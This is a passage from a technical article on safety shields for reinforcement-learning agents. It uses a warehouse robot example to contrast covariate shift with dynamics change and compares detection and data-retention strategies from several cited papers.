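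The result depended on exploration. The agent followed its exploration policy with probability 0.8 and otherwise picked another action at random. Without the random actions it adapted less reliably, because it rarely tried the action that had become the best. A change that affects only untried actions is dormant, and neither a tracker nor an alarm can detect it. The chain experiment also had no accidents, since a failed step only wasted time. To explore at the same rate in the warehouse, the robot would have to take an avoided or blocked lane on one trip in five.

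Suilen and colleagues' standard schedule also delays learning, because it updates the model only once some state-action pair has at least as many new observations as old ones. A robot that always took the main lane would make 2,000 more trips, and slip on the oily floor about 400 times, before the first update.

### The shortest useful memory

A shield with a short memory reacts quickly but has little evidence. Suppose the robot's shield computes a Hoeffding interval from only the most recent trips on the main lane and updates it after every trip. The table uses the same 95% confidence and 0.10 risk limit as before, along with expected numbers of slips.

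| Memory | Half-width | Main lane on a dry floor | Trips before the lane is blocked after the spill | Slips in that time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last 50 trips | 0.19 | Blocked | None | None |
| Last 500 trips | 0.061 | Allowed | 54 | 11 |
| Last 2,000 trips | 0.030 | Allowed | 551 | 110 |
| All trips | 0.030 at first | Allowed | 872 | 174 |

With a window of 50 trips, the interval is so wide that the shield blocks the lane even when it is dry. The window must contain at least 288 trips before the shield can allow a dry lane. A window of 500 works fairly well, though the CUSUM alarm needed only about 23 trips and five slips. CUSUM is faster because it tests for a particular pattern of change.

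A stricter risk limit makes the conflict worse, because the shield must use data from further back, when the law may have been different. Even with no slips, a shield using Clopper–Pearson intervals would need about 370 trips to show that the slip rate is below 0.01 and about 3,700 to show that it is below 0.001.

During the 54 trips in the table, the interval's guarantee doesn't hold, because its data come from two laws. To restore it, the engineers have to assume something about how the law can change. Suppose the slip rate can rise by at most ρ per trip. The average rate over the last w trips is then at most about ρw/2 below the current rate, so the upper bound becomes

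p̂ + √( ln(2/δ) / (2w) ) + ρw/2.

A longer window shrinks the second term and enlarges the third. For the main lane, where p̂ is 0.02, the best window keeps the bound below 0.10 as long as ρ is at most about 0.00008. A floor that wears smooth over thousands of trips meets this condition. The spill raises the slip rate by 0.18 at once, which is more than 2,000 times this limit.

### Choosing among models proved safe in advance

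Some engineers can't say how fast a law might change but can list the laws that might apply. In *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, Fulton and Platzer (2019) start with a list of candidate models, each with a proof that a certain set of actions keeps the system safe under that model. The agent may take only actions that are safe under every remaining candidate. After each step, the algorithm removes any candidate whose predictions don't match what happened, which gives the agent more freedom.

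If the accurate model is on the initial list, safety follows by induction. Observations never contradict that model, so the algorithm never removes it, and every action the agent takes is safe under it. The guarantee holds from the first step, before estimates converge. The agent can also learn faster by choosing safe actions whose outcomes the candidate models predict differently.

Fulton and Platzer tested the method on adaptive cruise control, in which a car keeps its distance from the one ahead. An unknown factor multiplied the car's acceleration and could differ between episodes. The method caused no crashes in 1,000 training episodes, compared with 204 for an earlier approach based on a single model.

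The factor stayed constant within each episode, and the proof depends on this. Suppose the list contains "dry" and "oily", each with firm limits on how the robot can move. On a dry floor, early observations eliminate "oily". When oil later spills, "oily" is the correct model but is no longer on the list, and new observations soon eliminate "dry" as well. In the published algorithm, an empty list allows every action, because no model remains to rule any out. Fulton and Platzer restore the full list in one experiment, where a car finishes crossing an intersection and approaches a pedestrian crossing, but the designers knew where one task ended and the next began. The robot has no such information about a spill, so restoring the list at the right time would require a change detector.

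Random outcomes also make it harder to eliminate candidates. A slip on a dry floor is unlikely but possible, so no single trip can rule out either a slip rate of 0.02 or one of 0.20. The algorithm would need a statistical test to remove candidates that differ only in their probabilities.

Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, consider finite lists too limited. They prove safety once for a whole family of laws, leaving the unknown quantities as symbols. One example is a train whose actual acceleration is θu + φ when the controller commands u. The shield needs a lower bound on the train's braking power, which depends on bounds for θ and φ. At 20 metres per second, a train guaranteed to brake at 0.5 metres per second squared needs 400 metres to stop. If measurements show that it can brake at 1.0, it needs only 200 metres, and the shield can let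 it accelerate for longer.

The measurements are noisy, so each new bound has some chance of being false. The shield limits the total chance of this, for example to one in a million, and each inference uses up part of that limit. Feng and colleagues don't let the agent choose measurements by their values, since it could then keep only the favourable ones.

This gives a finite-sample guarantee for a law that is unknown but fixed. The shield replaces a bound on θ only when the new one is tighter, so if the brakes wear out, the old bound stays in place and the train relies on braking power it no longer has.

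Feng and colleagues allow an unknown that varies with position, such as the slope of the track. They assume that its effect on acceleration changes by at most a fixed amount per metre, so a measurement taken some distance away still gives a valid bound, with an extra margin that grows with the distance. The robot's bound with ρ applies the same idea to time.

### A new place mistaken for a new law

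A separate estimate for each state-action pair stays out of date until the agent uses that pair again. Kwon and colleagues' encoder avoids this delay by sharing its weights across all states and actions, so a few steps in one place update the predictions everywhere. This is a major advantage if friction has changed across the whole floor, since the encoder can then predict the change even in a lane the robot has not yet entered.

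Tracking the law can also make a covariate shift look like a dynamics change. Suppose the robot's model uses one slip rate for both lanes, because the lanes were equally slippery in every training warehouse. While the robot takes the main lane, recent data give a slip rate of 0.02, and the shield allows both lanes. Then the robot moves to the shortcut, where the rate has always been 0.20. After ten slips in 50 trips, the estimate for both lanes is 0.20, so the shield blocks the main lane too, although nothing there has changed. If the shield's fallback rule sends the robot back to the main lane, the estimate falls to 0.02 again and the shield reopens the shortcut.

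A more flexible encoder could represent the two lanes separately, but data from one lane would then not determine all the weights. The least-squares problem would have many solutions, some of which would make the other lane look safe and others dangerous. Conformal prediction can't determine which of these is right, because its margin is calculated from errors in the lane the robot has been using. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that the mix of states and actions shifts as the policy acts, so they use an adaptive margin. But this margin can grow only after the robot has entered the new lane and the predictions have failed there.

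## Whether data can show which of the two has happened

A tracking shield can close the main lane when only the robot's route has changed. A better model would prevent some of these errors but not all, because a change in route and a change in dynamics sometimes fit the data equally well.

### The first trip down a lane

Let the transition law vary with time, and write P_t for the law at step t. The probability of an agent's whole record is

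L = Pr(s_0) × ∏ [ π_t(a_t | h_t) × P_t(s_(t+1) | s_t, a_t) ],

where h_t is everything the agent has observed up to step t. The law enters L only at the state-action pairs that the agent visited, and only at the times of those visits.

Suppose the robot takes the shortcut for the first time today, so the log contains no earlier shortcut trips. One hypothesis is that the slip rate there has always been 0.20, and the other is that it was 0.01 until an oil spill yesterday raised it to 0.20. These hypotheses differ only in the slip rate before the spill, and L has no factors for trips that the robot never made. The policy's factors are also the same under both hypotheses, because the robot chooses its actions from what it has observed. The likelihood ratio is therefore exactly 1, however many shortcut trips follow. If a test has a 0.9 probability of indicating a change after a spill, it has the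 same probability of indicating one when the shortcut was always slippery.

Only information from outside the record can show which of the two has happened. A cleaner may remember the spill, or the engineers may know that some causes affect every lane alike. For example, if damp weather makes all floors slippery, an unchanged slip rate on the main lane rules out damp weather as the cause but doesn't rule out a local spill.

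Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, use a task that takes this limit into account. An agent explores a small grid world freely and later has to detect a change in its dynamics. The correct answer is the first time step at which the observations differ from what the original world would have produced, which may be well after the dynamics changed. Across this and two other kinds of task, 517 human participants did much better than five frontier models. Warrier and colleagues attribute the gap partly to differences in exploration. If an agent never tried something in the original world, it has no earlier result to compare with later ones.

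### A short record is almost as bad

The robot's log does contain ten shortcut trips, all without a slip. Suppose the robot slips twice in its next ten. Fisher's exact test, the same ordering calculation that gave 14% for ten slips in 50 trips, now gives a p-value of

(10/20) × (9/19) = 0.24.

This is hardly evidence of a change. The p-value would fall below 0.05 only if the robot slipped at least four times in ten new trips, and a lane with a slip rate of 0.20 produces that many slips only 12% of the time. A Bayesian comparison with uniform priors on the slip rates slightly favours a constant rate, by 1.4 to 1.

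More new trips don't solve the problem, because the old record is too short. If one new trip in five ends in a slip, the p-value levels off near 0.11, the chance that a lane with that slip rate would produce the old record's ten clean trips. A p-value of 0.001 would require at least 31 clean trips from before the suspected change.

Rare outcomes cause the same difficulty even on the main lane. As Hamel-De le Court and colleagues point out, their confidence intervals can't prove that a transition is impossible, however many samples lack it. Suppose the robot tips over on the main lane for the first time after 2,000 trips. Something may have changed, or the risk may always have been one in 2,000, in which case there was a 37% chance of no fall in those trips. A common workaround is to assume a minimum probability for every possible transition. With a minimum of 0.01, the chance of 2,000 trips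 without a fall would be at most about two in a billion, so the first fall would be nearly conclusive evidence of a change, provided the assumed minimum is correct.

### Why the cause still matters

The shield should block the shortcut whatever the cause, because its slip rate is now 0.20. The cause matters for the data on other lanes. If the shortcut was always slippery, the 2,000 trips on the main lane are as good a guide as before. If somebody spilled oil yesterday, the oil may also have reached the main lane, either directly or on the robot's wheels.

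The main lane has a long record, so the engineers can test it directly. But in a warehouse with hundreds of lanes, the robot can't recheck them all, and most may have short records. The engineers then have to decide how much to trust old data without knowing whether anything has changed.

### A cell that is half dry and half wet

So far, an action taken in a given state has always had the same outcome probabilities. Many shields, however, use coarser states to reduce computation. In *Automata Learning meets Shielding*, Tappler, Pranger and colleagues (2022) replace each position in a slippery grid world with its terrain type and a list of the neighbouring tiles that are pits. Such simplification can make a covariate shift indistinguishable from a dynamics change.

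Suppose the shield's map treats one stretch of floor as a single cell. Half of it is dry, with a slip rate of 0.02, and half is wet, with a slip rate of 0.20. If 90% of the robot's visits are to the dry half, the slip rate for the cell is

0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.038.

If a new policy splits its visits evenly between the cell's two halves, the slip rate is 0.11, which is over the limit of 0.10. This can happen even if the robot doesn't sense the two halves, because it may approach the cell from a different side. The cell's measured transition law then changes even though the floor is the same.

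The general formula follows from the law of total probability. Let z be a cell and s an exact position within it. Of all the times the robot uses action a in the cell, the share that start from s is

ω(s | z, a) = d(s) π(a | s) / Σ d(x) π(a | x),

summing over all positions x in z. The cell's transition law is then

P(z′ | z, a) = Σ ω(s | z, a) × P(z′ | s, a),

summing over positions s in z, where P(z′ | s, a) is the total probability of landing anywhere in cell z′. Starre, Loog and Oliehoek (2022), in *An Analysis of Abstracted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use this formula with weights counted from the data. Allen, Parikh and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Markov State Abstractions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give a version in which the weights depend on the policy and can vary from one time step to the next, even under a fixed policy.

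The original factorisation kept the visitation distribution separate from the transition law, but it is now part of that law. If every position in a cell has the same slip rate, changing the weights on those positions has no effect. Otherwise, the cell's slip rate can move by at most the total variation distance between the old and new weights, multiplied by the gap between the highest and lowest slip rates in the cell. Here that limit is 0.4 × 0.18 = 0.072, which equals the rise from 0.038 to 0.11.

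Two earlier results depend on full states and fail for this cell. The first is that covariate shift can't make a correct interval wrong. After 2,000 visits under the old policy, Hoeffding's inequality gives the cell an upper bound of 0.068, which is below its slip rate under the new policy. The second is that a test on a single state-action pair has the same false-alarm guarantee under every policy. In that argument, the outcomes were one deck of cards written in advance, but this cell has two decks, and the robot's route determines which one it draws from. A CUSUM test set for a rise from 0.038 to 0.11, with the same threshold as before, would raise an alarm after about 145 visits to the cell. The cell would have become more dangerous for this policy, but engineers who took the alarm as evidence of a spill would be wrong.

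Starre and colleagues also found that successive outcomes from a cell may not be independent, because the way the agent leaves can affect where it next enters. They replace the usual inequalities with ones for martingales, which allow this dependence, and so recover guarantees for a standard learning algorithm when the positions in each cell behave similarly. But the estimate from the data is an average weighted according to the old policy, so the error for a new policy can be as large as the differences within the cell.

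The best remedy is to split the cell, provided the data show where in the cell each visit took place. Allen and colleagues train neural networks to find suitable states automatically, though no such method can recover information that the sensors never recorded. They prove that simplified states meeting two conditions still contain everything needed to predict the next state, and their training method approximately satisfies both conditions. In a six-by-six grid world that the agent saw only as noisy images, the learned states worked as well as the true positions.

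### Variables that no sensor records

The same formula applies to a hidden variable u, such as whether the floor has just been mopped:

P(s′ | s, a) = Σ Pr(u | s, a) × P(s′ | s, a, u),

summing over the values of u. Suppose the main lane has a slip rate of 0.20 just after mopping and 0.02 otherwise, and cleaners mop it every evening. A robot that moves half its trips to the evening will have a slip rate of 0.11. A robot that keeps its old timetable will have the same slip rate if the cleaners start mopping before half of its trips. The first case is a covariate shift and the second is a dynamics change, but a log of lanes and slips may look the same in both. Recording the time of each trip would separate them.

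A policy can also make an important variable look unnecessary. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, call this policy confounding. In one of their tests, an agent sees a green or purple signal at the start of a maze and has to reach the goal of the same colour at the far end. Once it has learned a separate path for each colour, its location alone shows which signal it saw, so it can ignore the signal from then on. Suau and colleagues then put ice in the middle of the maze, which made trained agents slide from one path to the other, and the agents could no longer choose the right goal.

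Both kinds of failure occur in this maze. The ice changed the transition law in the middle, but the agent made its wrong choices later, where the law was the same as before. It had been in those locations before, but not with this history. A transition model for a shield could drop a variable in the same way. Its predictions would be accurate on all the data from the current policy, so no test on those data could reveal the omission. Suau (2025), in *Breaking Habits*, found that a common training technique reduces the problem for policies. The technique uses the advantage function, which measures how much better an action is than the policy's average in that state, and gives less weight to the state-action pairs that the current policy favours.

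### Changes that leave no trace

The likelihood argument applies to the present as well as the past. If the robot always takes the main lane, oil on the shortcut doesn't affect any factor of L, so the change is dormant.

Nguyen and Huynh (2026), in *Diagnose, Recover, Certify*, study dormant changes in machines with several actuators, such as the motors in a robot's joints. Let P_0 be the original transition law, P_i the law after actuator i has weakened, and π_0 the current policy. The change is dormant if every possible trajectory τ has the same probability under both laws:

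Pr(τ | π_0, P_0) = Pr(τ | π_0, P_i).

Trajectories collected with π_0 have the same distribution under both laws if π_0 has zero probability of reaching any state-action pair where the laws differ. The trajectories start from the same distribution, and each further step then has the same probabilities under both laws. For example, a weakened motor may deliver only 35% of the force the controller commands. If the policy always commands zero force from that motor, the motor delivers zero force whether it is healthy or not.

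The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions of trajectories is therefore zero, so no statistic of the passive data can distinguish them, however much is collected. If an alarm uses only passive data, its probability of detecting a dormant change equals its probability of a false alarm.

Nguyen and Huynh's method, EG-MPT, therefore runs short probes, each of which briefly activates one unused actuator. For each probe, a learned model predicts the response x₀ of a healthy machine and the response x₁ of one whose actuator works at 35% strength. If x is the actual response, the score is

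S = (x − x₀) · (x₁ − x₀) / ‖x₁ − x₀‖,

which measures how far the response has moved in the direction that the fault would push it. The method sorts the score into one of five bins and uses Bayes' rule to update the probability that each actuator is faulty. It then picks the probe with the greatest expected reduction in risk for its cost. The same response also provides an estimate of how weak the actuator is, but the method uses this estimate only if the bin is more likely under a fault than under normal operation.

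The main tests used six simulated robots. In 80% of trials, one unused actuator dropped to 35% strength, and the robot later received a task that might require it. The robot had time for roughly three to seven probes in between. The table gives the percentage of faults each method detected before the new task. "Best rival" is the highest of the other methods' scores.

| Simulated robot | Actuators to check | Random probes | Best rival | EG-MPT |
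|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 1 | 99.0 | 99.5 | 99.5 |
| Hopper | 2 | 88.0 | 98.5 | 98.5 |
| HalfCheetah | 5 | 8.5 | 33.5 | 75.0 |
| Walker2d | 5 | 30.5 | 77.0 | 73.5 |
| Ant | 7 | 8.5 | 32.5 | 55.5 |
| Humanoid | 16 | 3.5 | 24.0 | 16.5 |

Nguyen and Huynh set the alarm for a false-alarm rate of 5%, so a passive detector would have found about 5% of these faults. Random probes did no better on Humanoid, which had more actuators than there was time to check. In a separate experiment on the four robots with the most actuators, EG-MPT detected 20% of faults when there was time for two probes, 48% with four and 69% with six. Dormant changes can be detected, but the number of probes has to grow with the number of things that could have changed.

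The method also calculates a minimum performance for each possible task and switches to a fallback policy if that minimum is too low. The minimum was supposed to hold with 90% probability, but in tests on four of the robots the violation rate was 15.4%, which was still the lowest of any method. The calculation relies on an accurate model of the fault, and Nguyen and Huynh say it is not a formal safety guarantee.

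The probes would be harder to run on a real robot. The tests assume that at most one actuator fails, and each probe starts from a saved simulator state, whereas a warehouse robot has to start from whatever state it is in. The most important gap for a shield is that the probes have no explicit safety constraints, which Nguyen and Huynh leave to future work.

### Blocked actions produce no evidence

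A blocked action produces no new data, so a shield creates dormant changes of its own. Suppose the shield blocks the main lane after the oil spill and a cleaner then removes the oil. The slip rate falls back to 0.02, but the robot no longer enters the lane, so it collects no data that would show the drop.

Unnecessary blocking mainly reduces reward, but it can also lead to an accident. If no action passes the test, the shield's fallback rule may pick a lane that the robot hasn't used for months. The safety estimate for that lane is then months out of date, and a slip may be the first evidence that the lane has changed.

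Some shields avoid this lack of data by allowing untried actions. During training, Tappler and colleagues' shield treats an untried action as leaving the agent as safe as before. Only the final shield treats untried actions as unsafe, since doing so earlier "would prohibit exploration". The shield in *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (Waga, Castellano and colleagues, 2022) also allows untried actions, unless they resemble actions that had bad outcomes.

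With this leniency, the agent has to have accidents before the shield can prevent them. In Tappler and colleagues' larger zigzag mazes, shielded agents consistently fell into pits at first. In the fourth-smallest maze, they began to reach the goal after about 7,000 episodes, roughly half as many as agents without a shield needed. The leniency doesn't help after a change. Once the oil is gone, the shield still blocks the main lane because the lane has already been tried and has a record of slips.

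Someone or something therefore has to override the shield to collect new data, as Brorholt and colleagues' agents do on a small share of steps and Gerogiannis and colleagues' random probes do on a schedule. Detection requires a minimum number of visits to every state-action pair, including dangerous ones that the agent must visit only a limited number of times for safety. The roughly five slips that CUSUM needs to detect the oil may be acceptable if a slip means a dropped box, but not if it means an injured worker.

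The violation budget that let the robot use the shortcut on 13% of its trips can sometimes meet both requirements. If the shortcut may have changed in any way since then, its worst-case slip rate is 1 instead of 0.43, and the robot may use it on only about 5% of trips, or one in 19. At that rate, the robot would collect 23 observations of the shortcut in about 440 trips without exceeding its risk limit.

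### When a safe probe exists

Some probes carry no such risk because the agent can turn back before it reaches danger. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) requires every exploratory plan to satisfy the safety constraints and end in a known safe set under all the dynamics that are still plausible. Such a plan can reveal a change only if it passes through at least one state where the changed and unchanged dynamics predict different observations. Each plan's data rule out some of the plausible dynamics, which makes more plans provably safe and lets the agent explore further.

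This process can't reach a safe policy if every way of getting there involves a policy that might be unsafe. The shortcut is an example in the robot's simple model, because each trip is a single step and the robot must take the whole lane to learn anything about it. With a more detailed model, the robot could test the shortcut safely by creeping a metre in, braking gently and backing out. This would work if a slip at that speed is harmless and grip at low speed helps predict grip at full speed.

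In experiments, cautious probing can yield nearly as much information as probing that ignores safety. *ActSafe* (2024) tested an explorer that plans for the worst case within its model's uncertainty. It compared this explorer with OPAX, which ignores safety and was also one of the methods Nguyen and Huynh compared theirs against. Both explorers covered the range of possible states well on a simulated pendulum, but only OPAX violated the safety constraints.

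Old measurements may already have ruled out a slippery floor, as with Fulton and Platzer's list of models. After a possible spill, the engineers have to put the laws of motion for a slippery floor back into the plausible set before the robot plans its next probe. The more kinds of change they allow for, the fewer plans are safe under all of them. If even creeping forward could cause a dangerous slip, the robot has no safe probe, and a person or another sensor has to inspect the floor.

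## What the wrong response costs

Until someone inspects the floor, the engineers have to choose a response without knowing whether the transition law has changed. The right response to a covariate shift is nearly the opposite of the right response to a dynamics change, so a wrong guess can have serious consequences.

### The right response to each failure

Every old observation is still valid after a covariate shift, so the engineers should keep all their data, use wide intervals where data are scarce and carefully collect more there. Brorholt and colleagues keep all their counts and recompute the shield at intervals, but recomputing it more often doesn't reliably make the final policy safer. In their aircraft environment, the final policy was unsafe in 12.9% of episodes when they updated the shield every 250 episodes and in 7.0% when they updated it every 2,000. In the gravity environment,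 the rates were 0.0% and 8.2%.

Collecting the missing data carefully is harder. Brorholt and colleagues also tried an optimistic shield, which tests each action against the best case in its interval, so it blocks only actions that the data show to be dangerous. Such a shield would start blocking the warehouse shortcut after about 213 more trips and 43 slips.

*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht et al., 2026) describes a more cautious method. A filter keeps the agent away from failures and from regions where its models are uncertain. The agent explores within those limits and retrains its models on the old and new data, which allows a less restrictive filter in the next round. In a task where a cart balances a pole and has to reach a goal far from the initial data, the agent failed at most once per training run. On a simulated walker with 17 state variables,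 the known region grew less and performance stagnated. In both tasks, the agent had at most a hundredth as many failures as the comparison methods.

After a dynamics change, old data may be wrong wherever the change could have reached. The robot should switch to its fallback controller while the engineers set those data aside, re-estimate the law and recompute the shield. The engineers have to judge how much of the old data to distrust. *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) describes the dilemma for agents that train on a replay buffer, a store of past transitions. A large buffer keeps stale data that interfere with the new, while a small one loses valid data about places the agent hasn't visited lately.

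One solution is to delete the oldest samples only in the neighbourhood of each new one. A neural network learns which states are neighbours from the number of actions it takes to get from one to another. In tests where the reward at one goal dropped but the transition law stayed the same, this helped several agents change their routes everywhere without forgetting the rest of the environment.

For the robot, local forgetting would work like a separate sliding window for each lane. With a window of 2,000 trips, the oily main lane would stay open for 551 trips, with 110 slips, as calculated earlier. If the oil had also reached lanes that the robot hasn't used since, their stale data would stay in the buffer.

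### Both errors in the warehouse

Suppose oil raises the main lane's slip rate to 0.20, but the engineers diagnose a covariate shift and pool the new trips with the old. After n more trips with the expected number of slips, the upper bound of the 95% Hoeffding interval is

(40 + 0.20n) / (2,000 + n) + √( 3.69 / (2 × (2,000 + n)) ).

As with the shield that kept all trips, the estimate passes the limit of 0.10 only after about 870 visits and 174 slips. CUSUM detects the change after about 23 visits and five slips, so the wrong diagnosis leads to roughly 169 more slips. If the log held 20,000 dry trips instead of 2,000, the estimate would pass the limit only after about 13,500 oily trips and 2,700 slips.

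Now suppose the robot has moved to the shortcut, where the slip rate was always 0.20, and the engineers mistake this for a dynamics change. They discard all their data, including the 2,000 valid trips on the main lane. Without those trips, the upper bound for the main lane is 1, so the shield blocks the lane. To reopen it, the robot needs about 289 new trips with slips on 2% of them, because fewer trips would leave the interval too wide even on a dry floor.

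| What happened | Response | Effect on the main lane | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil on the main lane | Set old data aside after the alarm | Blocked after about 23 visits | About 5 slips |
| Oil on the main lane | Pool old and new data | Blocked after about 870 visits | About 174 slips |
| Move to the shortcut | Keep all data | Stays open | No loss of the main lane |
| Move to the shortcut | Discard all data | Blocked until it has 289 new visits | 289 visits that the shield forbids |

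The robot can make those 289 visits only when it explores. If it explores by choosing between two lanes at random on 5% of trips, that takes about 11,600 trips.

Discarding everything can also cause accidents, because it deletes the record of slips on the shortcut. A robust shield would still block the shortcut, but a shield that permits untried actions, such as the one Tappler and colleagues use during training, would let the robot return and slip again.

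With tighter intervals, such as Clopper–Pearson, the dry main lane could reopen sooner, after 54 trips with a single slip. But if the engineers pooled their data after a spill, the lane would stay open longer, for about 1,260 trips and 250 slips, because the tighter upper bound takes longer to reach the limit.

Which error to risk depends on how bad a slip is. Let q be the probability that the law has changed, and suppose a slip does as much harm as c lost trips. Weighing 169 extra slips against 289 lost trips, discarding the data is better when

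q > 289 / (289 + 169c).

If a slip is no worse than a lost trip, the engineers should discard only when a change is at least 63% likely. If a slip is as bad as 100 lost trips, they should discard when a change is at least 1.7% likely.

### Forgetting after an alarm

*Changepoint-Aware World Models* (Yang, 2026) gives the most direct comparison of responses. The agent is DreamerV3, which learns a neural world model from a replay buffer and trains its policy inside that model. Yang's alarm uses a loss that DreamerV3 already computes, the KL divergence between the internal state inferred after an observation and the one predicted before it.

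The loss also drifts while the agent is learning, so a fixed threshold would set off the alarm during ordinary learning. Yang's detector instead takes one loss value every 100 frames of simulation and compares it with a rolling baseline, the previous 100 values up to a lag of five. The score z_t is the number of standard deviations by which the current loss exceeds the baseline's mean. A CUSUM with an allowance of 0.5 then adds up the scores, and the alarm fires when the sum exceeds 8.

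Yang trained one agent on a simulated two-legged walker for 150,000 frames, then doubled gravity or halved the strength of the motors and compared three responses. The passive agent kept training on its full buffer of about 150,000 transitions. The forgetting agent cut the buffer to the newest 10,000 transitions but kept its trained networks. The third agent kept its policy and its encoder, the network that interprets observations, but restarted its dynamics model from scratch. The table gives average returns over three runs with different random seeds.

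| Change | Frames after the change | Passive | Fresh model | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity doubled | First 30,000 | 268 | 171 | 323 |
| Gravity doubled | Next 60,000 | 256 | 441 | 459 |
| Motors at half strength | First 30,000 | 172 | 183 | 278 |
| Motors at half strength | Next 60,000 | 173 | 440 | 467 |

Stale data held the passive agent back throughout. The fresh model's performance crashed while it relearned the dynamics, but it eventually did about as well as forgetting. According to Yang, the encoder remains useful because gravity changes how the body moves but not how observations relate to the body's state.

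For these comparisons, Yang triggered the responses at the known time of the change. In a separate test with doubled gravity, the detector fired 200 to 1,000 frames after the change in all three seeds, with no earlier false alarm. Forgetting then beat passive training by 203 points in the later period. All the runs started from the same trained agent, so they provide little evidence of how much results would vary between agents.

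The forgetting agent did worse than the passive agent when gravity rose only 1.5-fold. The passive agent recovered to a return of about 900, roughly its old level, while the forgetting agent levelled off at about 716 because it had discarded old experience, much of which was still valid.

The rolling baseline can also absorb gradual change, so the CUSUM may miss it. Suppose the loss rises by 0.002 standard deviations per value. The baseline lags by about 55 values, so the average score is only 0.11, well below the allowance of 0.5. After 1,000 values the loss is two standard deviations above where it started, yet the CUSUM tends to fall back to zero. A sudden jump of that size would set off the alarm after about six values. Yang leaves gradual drift to future work.

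The alarm could also go off when the transition law has not changed. If an improving policy enters a coverage gap, the loss could rise and the agent would then discard valid data, as in the second warehouse error. Yang assumes that the agent has mostly finished learning before the change, which makes this less likely. Even after a real change, nearly all of the 10,000 transitions that the agent keeps are at first from before the change. Replacing them takes roughly 10,000 more frames, so a shield built on the same buffer would need a fallback in the meantime.

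### When old data become useful again

Yang, Thompson and Konidaris (2026) studied the choice of data more systematically in *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They ran the walker with its full history, with only the newest 10,000 transitions, and with a replay method that keeps a diverse mix of old and new experience. They averaged returns over five seeds.

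| Change | Full history | Newest 10,000 | Diverse mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motors permanently at half strength | 177 | 323 | 387 |
| One motor permanently dead | 232 | 404 | 418 |
| Motors alternate between full and half strength | 481 | 290 | 484 |
| No change | 936 | 735 | 816 |

The last row shows that forgetting when nothing has changed loses about a fifth of the return. Forgetting lost almost as many points when the old dynamics kept coming back. When the change was permanent, forgetting lost 154 points at 60% of normal motor strength but gained 68 at 50%, in runs from separately trained agents.

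A simple formula explains why the size of the change matters. Suppose old data have a bias M, the difference between the old and the current value of some quantity. If v_old and v_new are the sampling variances of the estimates from old and new data, the weight on the old estimate that minimises the mean squared error is

β = v_new / (M² + v_old + v_new).

For the main lane, 50 trips after the spill, M is 0.18 and the best weight on the old estimate is about 9%. Pooling gives it 98%, which would be right if the floor were still dry. However, the engineers don't know M. The formula also treats overestimating and underestimating the slip rate as equally bad, but underestimating it is more dangerous for a shield.

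Yang and colleagues also tried to choose automatically between the full history and the newest data. Their selector estimates how large the change is, based on how strongly the joints respond to commands, and estimates how well a transition's age predicts whether it is stale. It chose the better option in 19 of 24 recorded runs. In five runs where motor strength permanently halved, it detected every change one episode later but made the right choice in only three. In those runs, detecting the change was easier than deciding what to do with the old data, even with the whole recording available.

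The alternating case is a good reason to archive old data instead of deleting it. If a cleaner removes the oil, the data from the 2,000 dry trips becomes valid again. The engineers then need only enough evidence that the slip rate is back at 0.02 rather than still at 0.20. Each trip on a dry floor provides 0.153 nats of this evidence on average, so reaching odds of 1,000 to 1 takes about 45 trips, compared with 289 to rebuild the estimate from nothing.

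All these experiments measured return, not safety violations, and an agent can earn a high return while often breaking safety limits. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez et al., 2026) tested a simulated cheetah that had to stay below a speed limit while its legs were removed and restored. A standard algorithm earned the highest reward, 2,079, with an average total cost of 7,368 for breaking the limit. A method that penalised violations and protected what the agent had learned earlier earned 1,631 with a cost of 393. A cheetah that runs badly rarely breaks a speed limit, so poor performance could look safe in this test, whereas a warehouse robot that moves badly might hit a rack.

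Coursey and colleagues also plotted violations during training for three methods. All three had more violations just after a change, even though the safety rule stayed the same and the setup assumed that agents know when a change occurs. An agent can therefore still be unsafe while it adapts, even if it diagnoses the change correctly and immediately.

### Acting without a diagnosis

A shield can avoid choosing a diagnosis by keeping two models, one fitted to all the data and one fitted only to data since the alarm, and allowing only actions that both permit. After a spill, the model fitted to new data blocks the main lane at once. After a move to the shortcut, that model also blocks the main lane, because it has no data there, and the block lasts for the same 289 visits. The joint rule is therefore as safe as discarding all the data from before the alarm, but it restricts the agent just as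 much.

Checking the lane takes fewer scheduled trips if the engineers can narrow down what may have changed. Suppose they know that the main lane's slip rate is either still 0.02 or, if there is oil, 0.20. The 45 trips from the cleaning example would then be enough to conclude that a dry lane is dry. If the robot can skip a trip without risk, it can use the lane on half of its scheduled trips and keep its risk per scheduled trip at or below 0.10 even if there is oil. The 45 trips would then be spread over about 90 scheduled trips. With no limit on the change, the worst-case slip rate is 1, so the robot would have to start by using the lane on one scheduled trip in ten.

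Other filters continuously adjust how conservative they are. The one in *When World Models Lie* (2026) widens its uncertainty set when recent prediction errors grow, whatever their cause, and plans for the worst case within that set. It improved safety in simulation and on hardware, but it reacts to errors that have already happened and has no formal safety guarantee. Its calibration can also fail because the filter itself causes a covariate shift when it makes the robot take recovery actions that were missing from the calibration data.

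*LBA-CBF* (AL-Sunni, Radu and colleagues, 2026) extends the two-model idea to thousands of models. At each step, its filter ranks the models by their prediction errors over a short window and keeps those within a set tolerance of the best. From the commands that are safe under every model it kept, it then picks the one closest to the controller's own. A rejected model can return once the old observations have left the window, whereas Fulton and Platzer's algorithm removes a contradicted model permanently.

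AL-Sunni and colleagues prove that the system stays safe under several conditions. The most important are that the filter always keeps at least one model that doesn't overestimate safety, and that some command always passes. A large enough tolerance meets the first condition if the collection contains such a model, but the controller can't determine how large the tolerance must be.

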